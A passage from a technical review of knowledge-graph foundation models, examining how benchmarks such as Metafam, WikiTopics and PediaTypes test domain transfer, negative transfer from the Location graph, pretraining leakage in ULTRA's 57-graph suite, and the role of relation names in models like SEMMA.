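1. Start each tree with one person. Repeatedly choose a random member of the tree and add a child, up to 26 people, five levels and five branches per person.
2. Derive the family relations, which have 29 types, such as "mother of", "daughter of" and "uncle of".
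3. Make 50 trees for training, no two with the same structure. In each, hold out either some of the "mother of" and "father of" triples or some of the "son of" and "daughter of" triples.
4. Make 25 more trees for the test graph and permute the relation types. Hold out only triples that correspond to "mother of" and "father of".

The held-out triples recreate the conflict between Alice's and Dina's families in the previous section. For parents, the answer repeats the first relation type in a chain, and for children it repeats the second, apart from the gender. At test time the model needs only the rule for parents, but it has to work out from the inference graph that this is the right rule.

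According to the paper's main text, the test graph contains academic relations, such as "advisor of", but the appendix describes permuted family relations. The difference would not matter for a model that does not use relation names, as long as the structure was the same.

Metafam permutes the relation labels, so its training and test graphs have the same set of relation types, and by the strict definition it belongs to the new-entity setting. A model with a stored vector for each relation type can run on the test graph, but the vectors will mostly be wrong. For example, the label that meant "mother of" in training might mean "uncle of" in the test graph.

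Metafam's training and test graphs have similar structure, with average degrees of 21.9 and 22.7, because the same program generated both. Both are dense, since a family of 26 people has hundreds of relations once the program adds all the uncles and grandparents. Metafam therefore tests whether a model can choose between two learned patterns, not whether it can handle an unfamiliar structure.

### The designs side by side

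| Benchmark | Relation types | Entities | What differs in structure | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTopics | disjoint | may recur | density, number of relation types, probably patterns | Wikidata and its conventions |
| PediaTypes | treated as disjoint, though names overlap in the language pairs | different identifiers, often for the same things | differences between databases or language editions | subject matter, many facts from Wikipedia |
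| WikiTopics-MT, original | disjoint | may recur | as in WikiTopics, with two topics mixed in training | Wikidata and its conventions |
| FBNELL | 83 to 100 new ones, added to the old | may recur | frequency of the queried relation types | both sources, average density |
| Metafam | same labels with new meanings | new family trees | almost nothing | the program that generates the trees |

None of these benchmarks changes both the subject and the source. Zhou and colleagues come closest in an additional experiment, where they train models on WikiTopics and test them on FB15k-237, NELL-995 and YAGO3-10. These three graphs have up to 123,182 entities and average degrees from about 4 to 37. They come from other databases, but they are general-purpose graphs, so they also cover some of the subjects the models trained on.

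## How models score when the domain changes

### Entity and relation prediction on PediaTypes

In the eight PediaTypes tests, the models had to predict both entities and relation types. Zhou and colleagues used five random seeds and ranked each true answer against 50 random wrong ones, so random guessing gives a Hits@10 of 19.6%.

One of the models, GraphConv, is a graph neural network that ignores relation types, so it can use only the pattern of links and the distance between two entities. The table gives Hits@10 in percent for four of the eight tests and the average over all eight.

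| Training → test | Entity: GraphConv | Entity: InGram | Entity: ULTRA | Relation: GraphConv | Relation: InGram | Relation: ULTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → French DBpedia | 92.97 | 92.32 | 98.67 | 19.18 | 78.74 | 99.96 |
| English → German DBpedia | 83.58 | 90.82 | 98.34 | 19.19 | 48.72 | 99.92 |
| DBpedia → Wikidata | 40.59 | 61.44 | 92.00 | 19.46 | 77.75 | 99.54 |
| DBpedia → YAGO | 68.91 | 54.79 | 77.22 | 19.13 | 67.98 | 95.72 |
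| Average of all eight | 76.88 | 78.83 | 92.86 | 19.12 | 66.15 | 98.78 |

GraphConv comes close to ULTRA on entity prediction from English to French, and it beats InGram on four of the eight tests. On relation prediction it never does better than chance. All candidates in a relation query have the same two entities, so a model that ignores relation types cannot distinguish them. In an entity query the candidates are in different parts of the graph, and the true answer is usually closer to the query entity than 50 random entities are. Zhou and colleagues note that entity prediction on these graphs depends little on the relation type.

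Relation types matter more when the model has to rank the true entity first. From English to French, GraphConv's Hits@1 is 47.48%, compared with 82.21% for ULTRA. The near-perfect scores for relation prediction also fall under Hits@1. ULTRA scores 78.64% from English to French and 35.73% from DBpedia to YAGO, where ISDEA+ reaches 59.36%.

Some of InGram's weakness comes from its random starting vectors. DEq-InGram, which averages over ten sets of them, raises the average Hits@10 for relation prediction from 66.15% to 81.70%.

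These experiments do not show how much a model loses by changing graphs, because none of them trains and tests a model on the same graph. The low entity scores on YAGO could mean that patterns from DBpedia transfer badly, or that YAGO is harder.

### Training domains and held-out domains in WikiTopics

Zhou and colleagues trained models on mixtures of one to four WikiTopics domains and tested them on four others: art, awards, education and health. They also reported scores on the training domains. The table gives ULTRA's Hits@1 in percent, averaged over the relevant domains. Each figure comes from three seeds, and each query has 50 wrong candidates, so chance is about 2%.

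| Training domains | Entity: training domains | Entity: held-out domains | Relation: training domains | Relation: held-out domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 89.93 | 67.19 | 91.82 | 77.22 |
| Location | 36.92 | 43.04 | 28.31 | 13.06 |
| Infrastructure, Science | 87.44 | 67.49 | 92.79 | 80.07 |
| Infrastructure, Location | 64.19 | 62.98 | 82.34 | 48.69 |
| Infrastructure, Science, Sport | 68.40 | 66.97 | 92.03 | 79.28 |
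| Infrastructure, Science, Location | 64.09 | 63.08 | 83.65 | 22.42 |
| Infrastructure, Science, Sport, Taxonomy | 70.26 | 66.90 | 91.50 | 76.67 |
| Infrastructure, Science, Sport, Location | 68.71 | 65.88 | 91.84 | 69.89 |

After training on Infrastructure, ULTRA's entity score falls from 89.93% on that domain to 67.19% on the held-out ones. It is tempting to read the difference of 22.74 points as the cost of changing domain, but the held-out domains may also be harder. Write S(A→B) for the score on domain B after training on domain A. Then

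S(A→A) − S(A→B) = [S(A→A) − S(B→B)] + [S(B→B) − S(A→B)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between the two domains, and the second is the loss from training on a domain other than the one tested. If models trained on the held-out domains reached 70% on them, difficulty would account for 19.93 of the 22.74 points and the change of domain for only 2.81.

Other rows of the table suggest that difficulty matters a great deal. Adding Sport to Infrastructure and Science reduces the gap from about 20 points to 1.4, but only because the average score on the training domains falls, while the held-out score barely changes. After training on Location, ULTRA does better on the held-out entity queries than on those from Location.

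The missing control is S(B→B). If B is art, for example, this is the score of the same model trained on art and tested on the same held-out art triples with the same candidates. The training graphs should also be similar in size, so that the comparison doesn't mix the change of domain with a change in the amount of data.

### Negative transfer from the Location graph

Zhou and colleagues compare mixtures of equal size with and without Location, and identify it as a domain that causes negative transfer. In a mixture of three domains, replacing Sport with Location lowers ULTRA's relation prediction score on the held-out domains from 79.28% to 22.42%. Its entity prediction score falls much less, from 66.97% to 63.08%.

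The mixture with Location has the lower held-out score in 22 of the 24 comparisons, which cover four mixture sizes, two tasks and three models. One of the entity comparisons contains a misprint. The paper gives ULTRA's drop for Infrastructure and Location as 36.23%, but a drop of 6.7% follows from the scores beside it.

A comparison that adds Location to an existing mixture is closer to the usual definition of negative transfer. The figures are again Hits@1 on the held-out domains, before and after the addition.

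| Task | Location added to | ULTRA | DEq-InGram | ISDEA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | Infrastructure | 77.22 → 48.69 | 62.07 → 47.36 | 80.70 → 74.27 |
| Relation | Infrastructure, Science | 80.07 → 22.42 | 60.19 → 12.28 | 85.87 → 75.47 |
| Relation | Infrastructure, Science, Sport | 79.28 → 69.89 | 67.48 → 20.25 | 80.88 → 79.53 |
| Entity | Infrastructure | 67.19 → 62.98 | 47.22 → 42.18 | 39.79 → 38.50 |
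| Entity | Infrastructure, Science | 67.49 → 63.08 | 47.67 → 41.20 | 41.92 → 37.63 |
| Entity | Infrastructure, Science, Sport | 66.97 → 65.88 | 53.92 → 44.33 | 41.34 → 41.34 |

Adding Location never improves scores, and the size of the drop varies greatly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Location contains patterns that conflict with those of the other domains and that the models are not expressive enough to learn both.

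This can't be the whole explanation, because ULTRA has trouble with Location even without a second domain. When it trains on Location alone, it reaches only 28.31% on that graph's own relation queries. ISDEA+, by contrast, learns patterns from Location that carry over to other domains, at least for relation prediction. After training on Location alone, it scores 85.16% on that task in the held-out domains, almost equal to its best result with any mixture (85.87%).

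The size of the graph may also matter. Location makes up 70% of the known triples in the mixture with Infrastructure and Science, so if training draws triples in proportion to their number, the model trains mostly on Location. Adding Sport reduces Location's share to 50%, and ULTRA's relation score recovers to 69.89%. But the score does not always fall as Location's share rises. When Location is mixed with Infrastructure alone, its share is 79% and the score is 48.69%. Repeating the experiment with Location cut down to the size and density of the other graphs would help separate these explanations.

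ULTRA's design may make relation prediction especially fragile. Zhang and colleagues point out that ULTRA must run once for each candidate relation type, because it computes all its vectors relative to the relation type in the query. Relation prediction therefore compares scores from separate runs, while entity prediction ranks scores from a single run.

### More training domains

If models learned general patterns from each domain, adding domains should improve their predictions on new ones. Without Location, ULTRA's held-out entity score is 67.19% with one domain, 67.49% with two, 66.97% with three and 66.90% with four. ISDEA+ gains less than three points in total. DEq-InGram improves to 53.92% with three domains, then drops to 34.16% when Taxonomy is added as the fourth.

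Zhang and colleagues report a more favourable result for TRIX, which they trained on randomly chosen WikiTopics domains. Its average Hits@10 for entity prediction on other domains was 41.3% with one training domain, 45.9% with two, 45.8% with three and 48.3% with four. Health and Infrastructure account for more than half of the overall gain. The score on Sport did not improve (38.5% with one domain, 38.2% with four).

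WikiTopics has 11 domains, so training on four leaves seven for testing, but this experiment's results for four training domains cover eight. The scores may be averages over several random selections of training domains, each with its own test domains. Otherwise, at least one test domain was also in the training data.

The two studies use different models and metrics, so they don't directly contradict each other. Zhou and colleagues add domains in one fixed order, which makes it hard to distinguish the effect of adding a fourth domain from the effect of adding Taxonomy in particular. A clearer test would average over many domain mixtures of each size and keep the total number of training triples constant.

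### The same models on three larger graphs

Zhou and colleagues applied the models from these mixtures, without further training, to FB15k-237, NELL-995 and YAGO3-10. They conclude that the results agree with those on WikiTopics, but there are many exceptions. The next table compares ULTRA's average Hits@1 on the four held-out topics with its average on the three larger graphs.

| Training domains | Entity: topics | Entity: larger graphs | Relation: topics | Relation: larger graphs |
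|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, Science, Sport | 66.97 | 77.70 | 79.28 | 74.55 |
| Infrastructure, Science, Location | 63.08 | 51.91 | 22.42 | 58.32 |
| Infrastructure, Science, Sport, Taxonomy | 66.90 | 77.90 | 76.67 | 65.99 |
| Infrastructure, Science, Sport, Location | 65.88 | 80.22 | 69.89 | 49.26 |

In the three-domain mixture, Location hurts ULTRA's relation prediction most on the topics and its entity prediction most on the larger graphs. But ULTRA's best entity score on the larger graphs comes from a mixture that includes Location, and all three models predict entities better on those graphs when the fourth domain is Location rather than Taxonomy. Across mixtures of all sizes, Location lowers the relation score in 11 of 12 comparisons and the entity score in six.

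The effect of a training domain therefore depends on the test graph and the task as well as on the domain itself. The results for the number of training domains are also less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. DEq-InGram's entity score on the larger graphs rises with each added domain, from 22.12% to 39.41%, though the last one adds almost nothing. ULTRA's relation score rises from 59.64% to 74.55% with three domains, then falls to 65.99% with four.

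ULTRA's entity scores are mostly higher on the three larger graphs than on the WikiTopics test domains, even though the larger graphs come from other databases. Distance from the training data can't explain that, so this is another sign that the test sets differ in difficulty.

### Single topics and conflicting pairs

Zhou and colleagues also trained ISDEA+, InGram and DEq-InGram on each WikiTopics domain separately and tested them on each of the other ten, using five seeds, for a total of 550 results per model. ISDEA+ and DEq-InGram were much better than InGram at relation prediction, while all three were similar at entity prediction. ISDEA+ had the best Hits@1, and its results varied least between pairs of topics. Zhou and colleagues mainly discuss which model transfers best and don't examine whether models transfer better between related topics than unrelated ones.

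Zhou, Bevilacqua and Ribeiro used WikiTopics-MT to test whether a model can cope with two poorly matched training topics. They ranked each true triple against a mix of triples with wrong tails and wrong relation types, as they had when choosing the topics. The version of MTDEA in the table can sort relation types into up to six classes. Each cell gives Hits@1 and Hits@10 in percent.

| Training topics | Test topic | ISDEA | InGram | MTDEA |
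|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art and People | Health | 32.3 / 48.1 | 12.2 / 86.9 | 45.7 / 55.5 |
| Art and People | Taxonomy | 26.9 / 36.5 | 19.8 / 72.3 | 42.2 / 50.4 |
| Sport and Health | Location | 39.3 / 56.9 | 9.1 / 78.0 | 43.1 / 55.8 |
| Sport and Health | Science | 39.0 / 61.7 | 6.3 / 69.1 | 40.5 / 58.0 |

MTDEA has the best Hits@1 in all four tests, and InGram has the best Hits@10. The paper states that MTDEA beats ISDEA on every metric, but MTDEA's Hits@10 is lower on Location and Science. Part of MTDEA's advantage may come from its adjustment to the known facts of the test graph. The experiment has no models trained on only one of the two topics, so it can't show how much harm combining them did.

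The results on Metafam are easier to interpret because its builders put exactly two conflicting patterns into the data. When MTDEA divides relation types into two classes, its Hits@1 is 34.4%, compared with 29.2% for ISDEA, which treats all relation types alike. With four or six classes, MTDEA's score drops to about 17%. Separate classes can help, but a user with real data would not know how many to choose.

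### Changing the topic or the format

A graph from another field often differs in format as well as in subject. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) separate these two differences in *Evaluating Progress in Graph Foundation Models*, which compares eight models on 33 graphs from seven topic areas, including citation networks, online shops, finance and molecules. The graphs also vary in format. Some have several types of node, some have text or timestamps, and some are knowledge graphs.

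The models first trained on unlabelled graphs and then received one or five labelled examples per class from the test graph. The task was classification, not link prediction. On knowledge graphs, the models identified the relation type of a known link, which is similar to relation prediction but comes with labelled examples.

Three kinds of training allow a comparison of topic and format:

1. A broad mixture of topics and formats, which includes FB15k-237 and NELL.
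2. Citation networks only, with tests on other topics.
3. Graphs in one basic format, with a single type of link and no text or timestamps, followed by tests on other formats.

Broad training did at least as well as training on citation networks alone in five of the seven topic areas, measured by the share of models and datasets that improved. But similarity of topic predicted transfer poorly. On PCBA, a collection of molecules, a model called MDGPT reached 55.5% accuracy after broad training, which included other molecules, and 62.5% after training only on citation networks. Yu and colleagues conclude that differences between individual datasets matter more than the topic. Their conclusion fits the irregular effects of Location, although it comes from other models and another task.

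On graph format, they report that pretraining on a broad mixture usually helps on knowledge graphs and graphs with text, but often hurts on graphs with timestamps or several types of node. The one-example results on WN18RR don't support the claim about knowledge graphs. All eight models were more accurate there after pretraining on the basic format (14.6% on average) than on the broad mixture (13.4%). An ordinary graph convolutional network with no pretraining reached 15.5%. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the safest reading is that pretraining made little difference on WN18RR.

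Many of these models also ignore relation types, even on knowledge graphs. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about how to design a transfer test than about the abilities of ULTRA or TRIX.

### FITTER and graphs with timestamps

Pan, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *FITTER*, tested transfer between temporal knowledge graphs, in which every fact has a timestamp. A query such as (country A, negotiates with, ?, 3 May) asks for the answer at a particular time. Their model, FITTER, extends ULTRA in three steps:

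1. It puts the timestamps of a graph in order and numbers them. One step can be 15 minutes in one graph and a year in another. The model encodes number i by the values sin(ωi) and cos(ωi) for several frequencies ω, so it needs no learned vector for any date.
2. It passes messages once over the whole graph and once over a window of time around the query, and the encoded times affect each message.
3. It combines the two results with a weight α and scores the candidates.

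Pan and colleagues trained FITTER on each of three graphs of news events and tested it on the other five graphs in their collection, for 15 tests in total. When trained on ICEWS14, which covers events in 2014, FITTER averaged 35.7% Hits@1, compared with 27.2% for TRIX, 24.0% for ULTRA and 5.0% for InGram. All entities were candidates, which makes these tests harder than those with 50 wrong answers.

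The 15 tests differ greatly in how much the domain changes. Four stay within ICEWS, a single database of political events. ICEWS05-15 includes the year that ICEWS14 covers, so their entities, relation types and timestamps can be called disjoint only if one ignores what the names refer to. Another five move between ICEWS and GDELT, which also records events. The remaining six move from events to encyclopedic facts in YAGO and WIKI.

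The highest scores are on YAGO, where FITTER has an MRR of 0.792 after training on ICEWS14. Over 90% of YAGO's test queries also appear at the previous timestamp, so a model can do well there by repeating recent answers, a useful but narrow skill for such data. FITTER also uses validation triples from the test graph to choose α and the length of the time window, so the tests are not strictly zero-shot.

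Pan and colleagues left GraphOracle, another 2026 model, out of these tests because they had found data leaks in its original evaluation and the corrected version was too slow. When GraphOracle was trained and tested on ICEWS14, its corrected MRR was 0.376, well below ULTRA's 0.495.

### Better transfer or a better model

For three of the graphs in FITTER's experiments, Pan and colleagues also trained the models on the test graph's own training data, a control that is missing from WikiTopics. The table gives the MRR in both cases.

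| Test graph | Training graph | ULTRA | FITTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS14 | ICEWS14 | 0.495 | 0.583 |
| ICEWS14 | ICEWS05-15 | 0.465 | 0.515 |
| ICEWS14 | GDELT | 0.336 | 0.437 |
| ICEWS05-15 | ICEWS05-15 | 0.451 | 0.590 |
| ICEWS05-15 | ICEWS14 | 0.301 | 0.429 |
| GDELT | GDELT | 0.200 | 0.245 |
| GDELT | ICEWS14 | 0.170 | 0.261 |
| GDELT | ICEWS05-15 | 0.179 | 0.189 |

FITTER beats ULTRA in every row, including those where the graph doesn't change. Over the five transfers, ULTRA scores an average of 0.078 lower than when trained on the test graph, and FITTER scores 0.083 lower. FITTER's advantage therefore seems to come from using timestamps, which ULTRA ignores, rather than from losing less when the graph changes. Tests without the time encoding support this, since the encoding adds 0.081 to FITTER's MRR within ICEWS14 but only 0.040 on the transfer from ICEWS14 to ICEWS05-15, where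 it also lowers Hits@10 from 62.1% to 55.3%.

TRIX presents a different picture. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the suite of 57 graphs that includes WikiTopics-MT, and they give these averages for the 23 fully inductive ones:

| Task | Model | Zero-shot MRR | Fine-tuned MRR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity prediction | ULTRA | 0.345 | 0.397 | 0.052 |
| Entity prediction | TRIX | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.033 |
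| Relation prediction | ULTRA | 0.785 | 0.823 | 0.038 |
| Relation prediction | TRIX | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.008 |

The graph used for fine-tuning usually comes from the same source as the test graph, so fine-tuning can serve as a rough substitute for training in the test domain. The two models are almost equal at entity prediction after fine-tuning, but TRIX is better without it. This suggests that TRIX loses less performance than the other model when neither has been trained on data from the test domain.

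The evidence is indirect. Fine-tuning lasted only three short epochs, so the fine-tuned scores may understate what training in the domain could achieve, and may do so by different amounts for the two models. The averages also combine WikiTopics-MT with 15 other graphs, most of them built with InGram's procedure. TRIX's zero-shot lead in entity prediction is about the same on the new-entity and transductive graphs (0.024 and 0.027) as on the fully inductive ones (0.023), so these figures give no evidence that the lead is specific to the tests that separate topics.

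## Overlap that remains through pretraining graphs and relation names

In a zero-shot test, the model gets no further training on the test graph, but it may have seen the same facts, or others from the same source, during its original training. This matters for most published scores of knowledge-graph foundation models, because nearly all those scores come from the suite of 57 graphs that Galkin and colleagues assembled for ULTRA.

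### Where the 57 graphs come from

Three of the graphs are used for pretraining: FB15k-237 (from Freebase), WN18RR (WordNet) and CoDEx-M (Wikidata). The other 54 are test graphs, of which 13 are labeled transductive, 18 new-entity and 23 fully inductive. The labels describe how each test graph relates to the training graph its builders paired it with. A zero-shot model never uses that paired graph, so the labels don't show how much the test graph differs from the pretraining data.

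Galkin and colleagues write that ULTRA in practice works in the fully inductive setting on all 54, because their entities, relation types and structures differ from those in pretraining. Kim and colleagues likewise describe all entities and relation types in the zero-shot tests as unseen, and *Boosting Knowledge Graph Foundation Models via Enhanced Negative Sampling* (2026) calls the two sides "totally disjoint". But a count of the test graphs by source gives a different picture:

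| Source | Transductive | New-entity | Fully inductive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| Freebase and NELL | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| WordNet | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Wikidata | 3 | 2 | 12 | 17 |
| NELL | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Other | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The first four rows cover 37 graphs, about two thirds of the suite, that share a source with the pretraining data. Pradel counted 27 such graphs among 40. The source is less certain for four of the 37. Pradel labels three small graphs called HM as derived from Hetionet, but WordNet is the more likely source because they have 11 relation types, like WN18RR, while Hetionet has 24. The fourth, HM:indigo, has 229 relation types and probably comes from FB15k-237.

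### What FB-100 shares with pretraining

FB-100, one of InGram's datasets, has an inference graph with 77 relation types, none of which occur in FB-100's own training graph. But both graphs come from FB15k-237, so all 77 were in ULTRA's pretraining data.

ULTRA's pretraining data also included most of the answers. The training part of FB15k-237 contains 272,115 of its 310,116 triples, or 88%. If Lee and colleagues drew FB-100 from the whole graph, about 2,040 of its 2,329 test triples were in ULTRA's pretraining data, and if they drew it from only the training part, all of them were. FB-100 therefore shares facts, schema and style with the pretraining data.

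Other graphs overlap less with ULTRA's pretraining data. The version of FB15k-237 with 10% of the training triples takes its known facts from that data, but its test triples come from the original test set, which ULTRA did not train on. The WikiTopics health graph follows the same Wikidata conventions as CoDEx-M and perhaps shares a few relation types and facts with it. Hetionet has a separate biomedical schema.

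FB-100 is much closer to an in-distribution test than its label would lead you to expect, because pretraining fitted ULTRA's weights to the patterns around the same facts. ULTRA can't simply look up those facts, since it stores nothing about individual entities and has only about one weight for every three pretraining triples.

### SEMMA's check for shared triples

Arun, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *SEMMA*, searched the test graphs for triples from the pretraining data. They distinguish indirect leakage, where the pretraining data included known facts of the inference graph, from direct leakage, where it included the test triples themselves. They report that 30 of the 54 graphs contain at least one pretraining triple, then repeat their comparison on 22 graphs that contain none, which leaves two graphs unaccounted for.

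Their model, SEMMA, adds information from relation names to ULTRA. The table gives the average zero-shot MRR before and after they removed the affected graphs:

| Test graphs | ULTRA, all | ULTRA, unaffected | SEMMA, all | SEMMA, unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully inductive (23; 8) | 0.344 | 0.388 | 0.350 | 0.399 |
| New-entity (18; 7) | 0.428 | 0.347 | 0.447 | 0.357 |
| Transductive (13; 7) | 0.316 | 0.300 | 0.316 | 0.295 |
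| All (54; 22) | 0.365 | 0.347 | 0.374 | 0.353 |

ULTRA's overall average falls a little, but its average on the fully inductive graphs rises. These changes can't measure the effect of leakage, because the remaining graphs may be easier or harder. A proper control would test one model on the same graph with and without that graph's source in the pretraining data.

Arun and colleagues conclude that SEMMA keeps its advantage. Its lead shrinks from 0.009 to 0.006, about equal to the standard deviation between runs on the 22 graphs. A hybrid version does slightly better (0.356), but it uses validation triples from each test graph to decide whether to switch the text off, so it is not strictly zero-shot.

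The check can also flag a graph for a single shared triple and miss one that has the same facts under different identifiers. Only 17 of the 54 test graphs in the count above come entirely from sources not used in pretraining, so at least five of the 22 still share a source with it. Arun and colleagues warn that the suite relies on a few popular graphs and may overestimate generalization to new domains.

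### How much a shared source helps

Pradel compared ULTRA with the small graph attention network described earlier, which had trained only on a piece of Freebase. These are the average MRRs by source:

| Source (test graphs) | In training data of | Pradel's network | ULTRA, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase (8) | both | 0.434 | 0.436 |
| WordNet (4) | ULTRA only | 0.555 | 0.517 |
| Wikidata (14) | ULTRA only | 0.269 | 0.300 |
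| NELL (9) | neither | 0.469 | 0.464 |

If a shared source were a large advantage, ULTRA should lead clearly on both WordNet and Wikidata. It leads only on Wikidata, although its published WordNet average (0.575) would put it ahead on WordNet too. Pradel also retrained the network on CoDEx-Small, a Wikidata graph. Its MRR on the Wikidata tests fell by 0.003 and its average over all 40 graphs fell by 0.059, so a matching source is evidently not enough to make a good training graph.

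Some evidence suggests that distant domains are harder. *KGPFN* reports large gains from fine-tuning on graphs that differ markedly from the pretraining data. For example, MRR rose from 0.116 to 0.291 on ConceptNet100k and from 0.276 to 0.405 on Hetionet. But both datasets are transductive, so fine-tuning used the inference graph itself, and the gains can't be attributed to the difference in domain alone.

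Pradel moved further from the suite by testing on two relational databases, one about Formula One and one of online posts and comments. Each row becomes an entity, and each column that refers to another table becomes a relation type, such as the link from a race result to its driver. The released three-graph version of ULTRA beat a ranking by number of links on only one of 13 columns in the racing database and none of 11 in the posts database. A version with a broader pretraining mixture beat both of Pradel's controls on five columns in each database. Pradel calls the experiment a preliminary probe, but it suggests that a good average on the suite may not carry over to a new kind of source.

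### What relation names carry from graph to graph

Freebase and Wikidata use different identifiers for a person's place of birth. A model that ignores names treats these as unrelated relation types until it finds a similarity in the graph. A model that reads the names can connect them immediately and apply what it learned about birthplaces in one graph to the other. Arun and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 500,000 datasets which found that names and formal meanings share a significant amount of information.

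SEMMA uses this information in three steps:

1. GPT-4o receives each relation name with one example triple, and writes a cleaned-up name and a short description.
2. An embedding model turns the original name, the cleaned-up name and the description into vectors, and SEMMA adds them up.
3. SEMMA links relation types whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, passes messages along these links, and combines the result with the vectors from ULTRA's relation graph.

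For such a model, graphs with disjoint identifiers can still share information. In the per-graph results, names raise the MRR on WN18RR v1 from 0.615 to 0.724 but lower it on YAGO3-10 from 0.467 to 0.394.

Language models introduce a second kind of overlap, because they may have read the facts during their own training. *DuetGraph* (2025) estimates that BERT, the language model behind two text-based link predictors, had already seen over 70% of the entity texts in WN18RR. The estimate is based on how well BERT predicts the least likely words in each text. A definition of "cat" that begins with "feline mammal" nearly answers the query for its broader class, although knowing a text isn't the same as knowing a test triple. SEMMA is less exposed to this problem because it uses entity names only in the single example triple that GPT-4o receives for each relation type.

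### Relation types with no known facts

Arun and colleagues also built a harder test, in which the queried relation types do not occur in the inference graph at all. In the ordinary fully inductive setting, a relation type is new to the model but has known facts at test time. The harder version removes those facts:

1. Combine the known facts and test triples of an existing test graph.
2. Choose some relation types at random and remove all their triples.
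3. Draw the new inference graph from the triples that remain.
4. Draw the new test triples from the removed ones, keeping only those whose entities occur in the inference graph.

This imitates a database that has just gained a new relation type. ULTRA's relation graph joins two relation types when they share an entity, so a type without known facts has no edges. It exchanges no messages with other types and ends up with the same vector as any other type without known facts. For a given head entity, ULTRA therefore ranks the candidates the same way whichever of these types the query contains.

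Every doubly equivariant model must give equal scores to two relation types that have no triples, because swapping them leaves the graph unchanged.

The table compares the harder test with the ordinary one on the two graphs that Arun and colleagues used:

| Graph | Queried relation types | ULTRA MRR | SEMMA MRR | ULTRA Hits@10 | SEMMA Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBNELL | have known facts | 0.474 | 0.482 | 0.638 | 0.655 |
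| FBNELL | have none | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.135 |
| Metafam | have known facts | 0.155 | 0.258 | 0.565 | 0.530 |
| Metafam | have none | 0.098 | 0.180 | 0.138 | 0.338 |

SEMMA scores about twice as high as ULTRA in the harder test, and Arun and colleagues say it still performs competently. That seems generous for FBNELL, where SEMMA's MRR falls by nearly nine tenths. The new inference graphs are also smaller, which may explain part of the drop in both models.

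In one of their examples, the models predict which organizations a newspaper, the Tribune, collaborates with and which it competes with. ULTRA gives the same ten answers in the same order to both questions. The relation names help SEMMA distinguish the questions, but only slightly in this case, since its two lists share nine of their ten answers and have the same top four.

### Nonsense words and shuffled numbers

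Zhang and colleagues tested the opposite dependence in their paper on TRIX, by taking familiar names away from a language model. They put the whole of CoDEx-S, a small Wikidata graph, into the prompt, about 700,000 tokens, and asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to choose the relation type between two entities. There were three versions:

- In the first, all names were real. One question was about the relation between the mathematician Gaspard Monge and France.
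- In the second, words such as "foo" and "bar" replaced the names of the head entity's neighbours and of the relation types that link it to them. Other names stayed the same.
- In the third, every entity and relation type had a number. The prompt included a key from names to numbers, and the numbers changed in each run.

| Version | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real names | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
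| Nonsense words | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| Shuffled numbers | 0.346 | 0.731 | 0.615 |

TRIX has a Hits@1 of 0.935 and ULTRA 0.820 in every version, since neither uses names. With shuffled numbers, Gemini gave the same answer in all three runs for only 38.5% of the queries.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the language model relies on the meaning of names and fails to use the graph. The results fit the claim about names well, but the claim about the graph is too strong. A score of about 0.65 is far above chance with 42 relation types, although the names left in place may have helped. The third version also tests whether the model can look up thousands of numbers in a very long prompt.

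The sample had only 30 queries, so the drop from 0.933 to 0.667 means 20 correct answers instead of 28. ULTRA's score of 0.820 is impossible with 30 queries, so the graph models were probably tested on a larger set. For entity prediction, Zhang and colleagues used the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose Hits@10 was only 0.308 even with real names. With nonsense words it ranged from 0.212 to 0.327, so there was no clear loss.

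Both Gemini models date from 2024, and language models have since become much better at reasoning and handling long inputs, so the results may not hold for current models.

### When names are fair evidence

Someone who adds a relation type called "supplier" to a company's graph knows what it means before entering any facts. A system that completes the graph can also use the name, so withholding the name would make the test less realistic. Arun and colleagues argue that virtually all real graphs have some text for their relation types, even if privacy rules hide the names of entities.

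However, Zhang and colleagues point out that relation names can be confidential or unknown to the language model. Galkin and colleagues left text out of ULTRA partly because a model for general English may not suit a specialist field or another language. Scores obtained with familiar English names are too optimistic for these uses.

Relying on facts that a language model has memorized needs a separate justification. Those facts are useful for completing a graph of famous people, because the same public knowledge is available in deployment. But a company's private list of suppliers was probably never in the training data, so a high score on famous people is weak evidence of how well the model would complete a graph of those suppliers, even if the relation names are equally clear in both graphs.
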